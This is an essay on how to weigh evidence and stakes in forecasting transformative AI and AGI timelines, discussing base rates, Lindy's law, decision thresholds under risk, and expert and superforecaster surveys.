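Karnofsky concluded that the burden was real but not enormous. It is far heavier for another of Karnofsky's claims, that there is a 15% to 30% chance this is the most important century in history. Even on assumptions that favour the idea, the base rate for any given century is about 1 in 1,000, so the evidence has to be about 180 to 430 times as probable if this is the most important century as if it isn't. A reader objected that transformative AI could arrive this century without making it the most important one. That seems right, so someone who forecasts only the technology doesn't take on the heavier burden.

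The first approach is close to Lindy's law, but it points the other way from Alexander's essay. AI research began in earnest in 1956, so the world has gone seventy years without AGI, and Gott's rule gives an 87.5% chance that it will go another ten. This forecast is compatible with continued progress, which the rule also favours, because AI could improve for ten more years and still fall short of AGI. But people on either side can cite Lindy's law, so to settle the disagreement they have to compare AI's present abilities with the ones AGI requires.

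People also commonly use the history of AI hype as a base rate. Karnofsky found that the worst of the hype came between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts after that predicted human-level AI in the medium term. The latest predictions therefore don't follow an unbroken run of failed ones. One sceptical reader of Alexander's second essay still wanted believers to compare their forecasts carefully with past failures and explain why they weren't making the same mistakes. That is a reasonable request, and counting past forecasts and their outcomes would answer it better than anecdotes from either side.

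### Arguments from the stakes

Another argument makes the burden depend on what could go wrong. Discussing a METR graph, a forum writer argued that someone who wants to put their savings into AI companies should have to show that the trend will continue, because a plateau would ruin them, while someone who looks at the same graph and dismisses the risk that AI will destroy humanity should have to show that the trend will stop.

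The conclusion about savings and safety can be right about what to do, but it isn't a forecast. Suppose the chance that the trend reaches a dangerous level is 30%. An investor who would gain or lose the same amount should stay out, because they need a chance above 50%. A safety measure that costs 1, and saves 19 after that cost if the danger is real, is worth buying at any chance above 5%. The same person can therefore decline the shares and buy the safety measure without changing their forecast. To talk them out of the measure, a critic would need evidence about eight times as probable if the danger isn't real as if it is, which would bring 30% down to 5%.

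The critic can also dispute how much the measure would sacrifice. A long ban on training new models, for example, might give up medical and scientific benefits as large as the net loss it averts. The threshold would then be 50%, so a 30% chance wouldn't be enough.

The sceptical reader on Astral Codex Ten complained that people argue from a 10% or 25% chance of disaster and then behave as if it were nearly certain, for example by moving money from starving children to AI research. Another reader replied that someone who believes the chance is 90% can fairly argue from 10%, if 10% is enough to justify the policy. Both have a point. Anyone who argues from 10% can defend the policies that a 10% chance justifies, but has to defend a higher number to support policies that need one.

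Ord makes a similar argument for preparing early. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because it probably won't erupt. But Ord also defends slower projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. One reader who replied on the forum thread *Broad Timelines* agreed with much of this but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because plans are easier to fit to a world like today's and a sudden arrival would be more dangerous. Someone could accept both that advice and Ord's 2038 median, so a person's choice of work is poor evidence of their forecast.

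### Three claims that need separate support

In much of the argument, people treat three claims as one: that measured capabilities will keep rising, that they will reach a particular level by a particular date, and that society will change as fast as the technology does. Someone might give the first an 80% chance over five years, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 40% chance if both are true. They would then give all three together a 16% chance, so they could be confident that the trend will continue and still doubt that the world will look very different in 2031.

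Alexander's use of Lindy's law directly supports only the first claim. To support the second, a forecaster also has to say which level matters and why METR's tasks, or some other measure, would show that AI had reached it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept the first claim and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They are more doubtful about the second, because they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They mainly dispute the third claim, since they expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves. If AI finds promising drugs faster, those drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. They see this as a reason to find faster ways to test drugs,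 not as proof that AI will change little.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argued that where mistakes are dangerous, organisations adopt AI methods decades after researchers invent them. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. This is good evidence that a high test score doesn't guarantee a useful product, but weaker evidence about the AI systems that people with short timelines have in mind, which could themselves do much of the work of testing and installing new tools.

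Panels of forecasters also give very different answers to the three claims. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey with separate questions on METR's time horizons, the arrival of AGI and AI's effect on society by 2040. It used a demanding definition of AGI, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

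Those dates are at least twenty years later than the AI Futures group's 2027, but the two forecasts are compatible. A company could automate its AI research long before AI outperforms the best people in every office job. Todd's finding that superforecasters expected progress to be too slow is a reason to make their date somewhat earlier. But Todd scored eighteen months of progress, which is mostly evidence about when AI research will be automated and little evidence about how long the last few occupations will take.

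People who agree on the second claim can still disagree about the third, and a survey can measure this by stipulating the second. METR (2025) tried this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The survey described several hypothetical results about AI's ability to do AI research and asked what would follow for the speed of progress and for society. Eighteen people are too few to settle anything, but with a larger panel the method could show whether someone who expects little change doubts the technology or doubts that society would respond to it.
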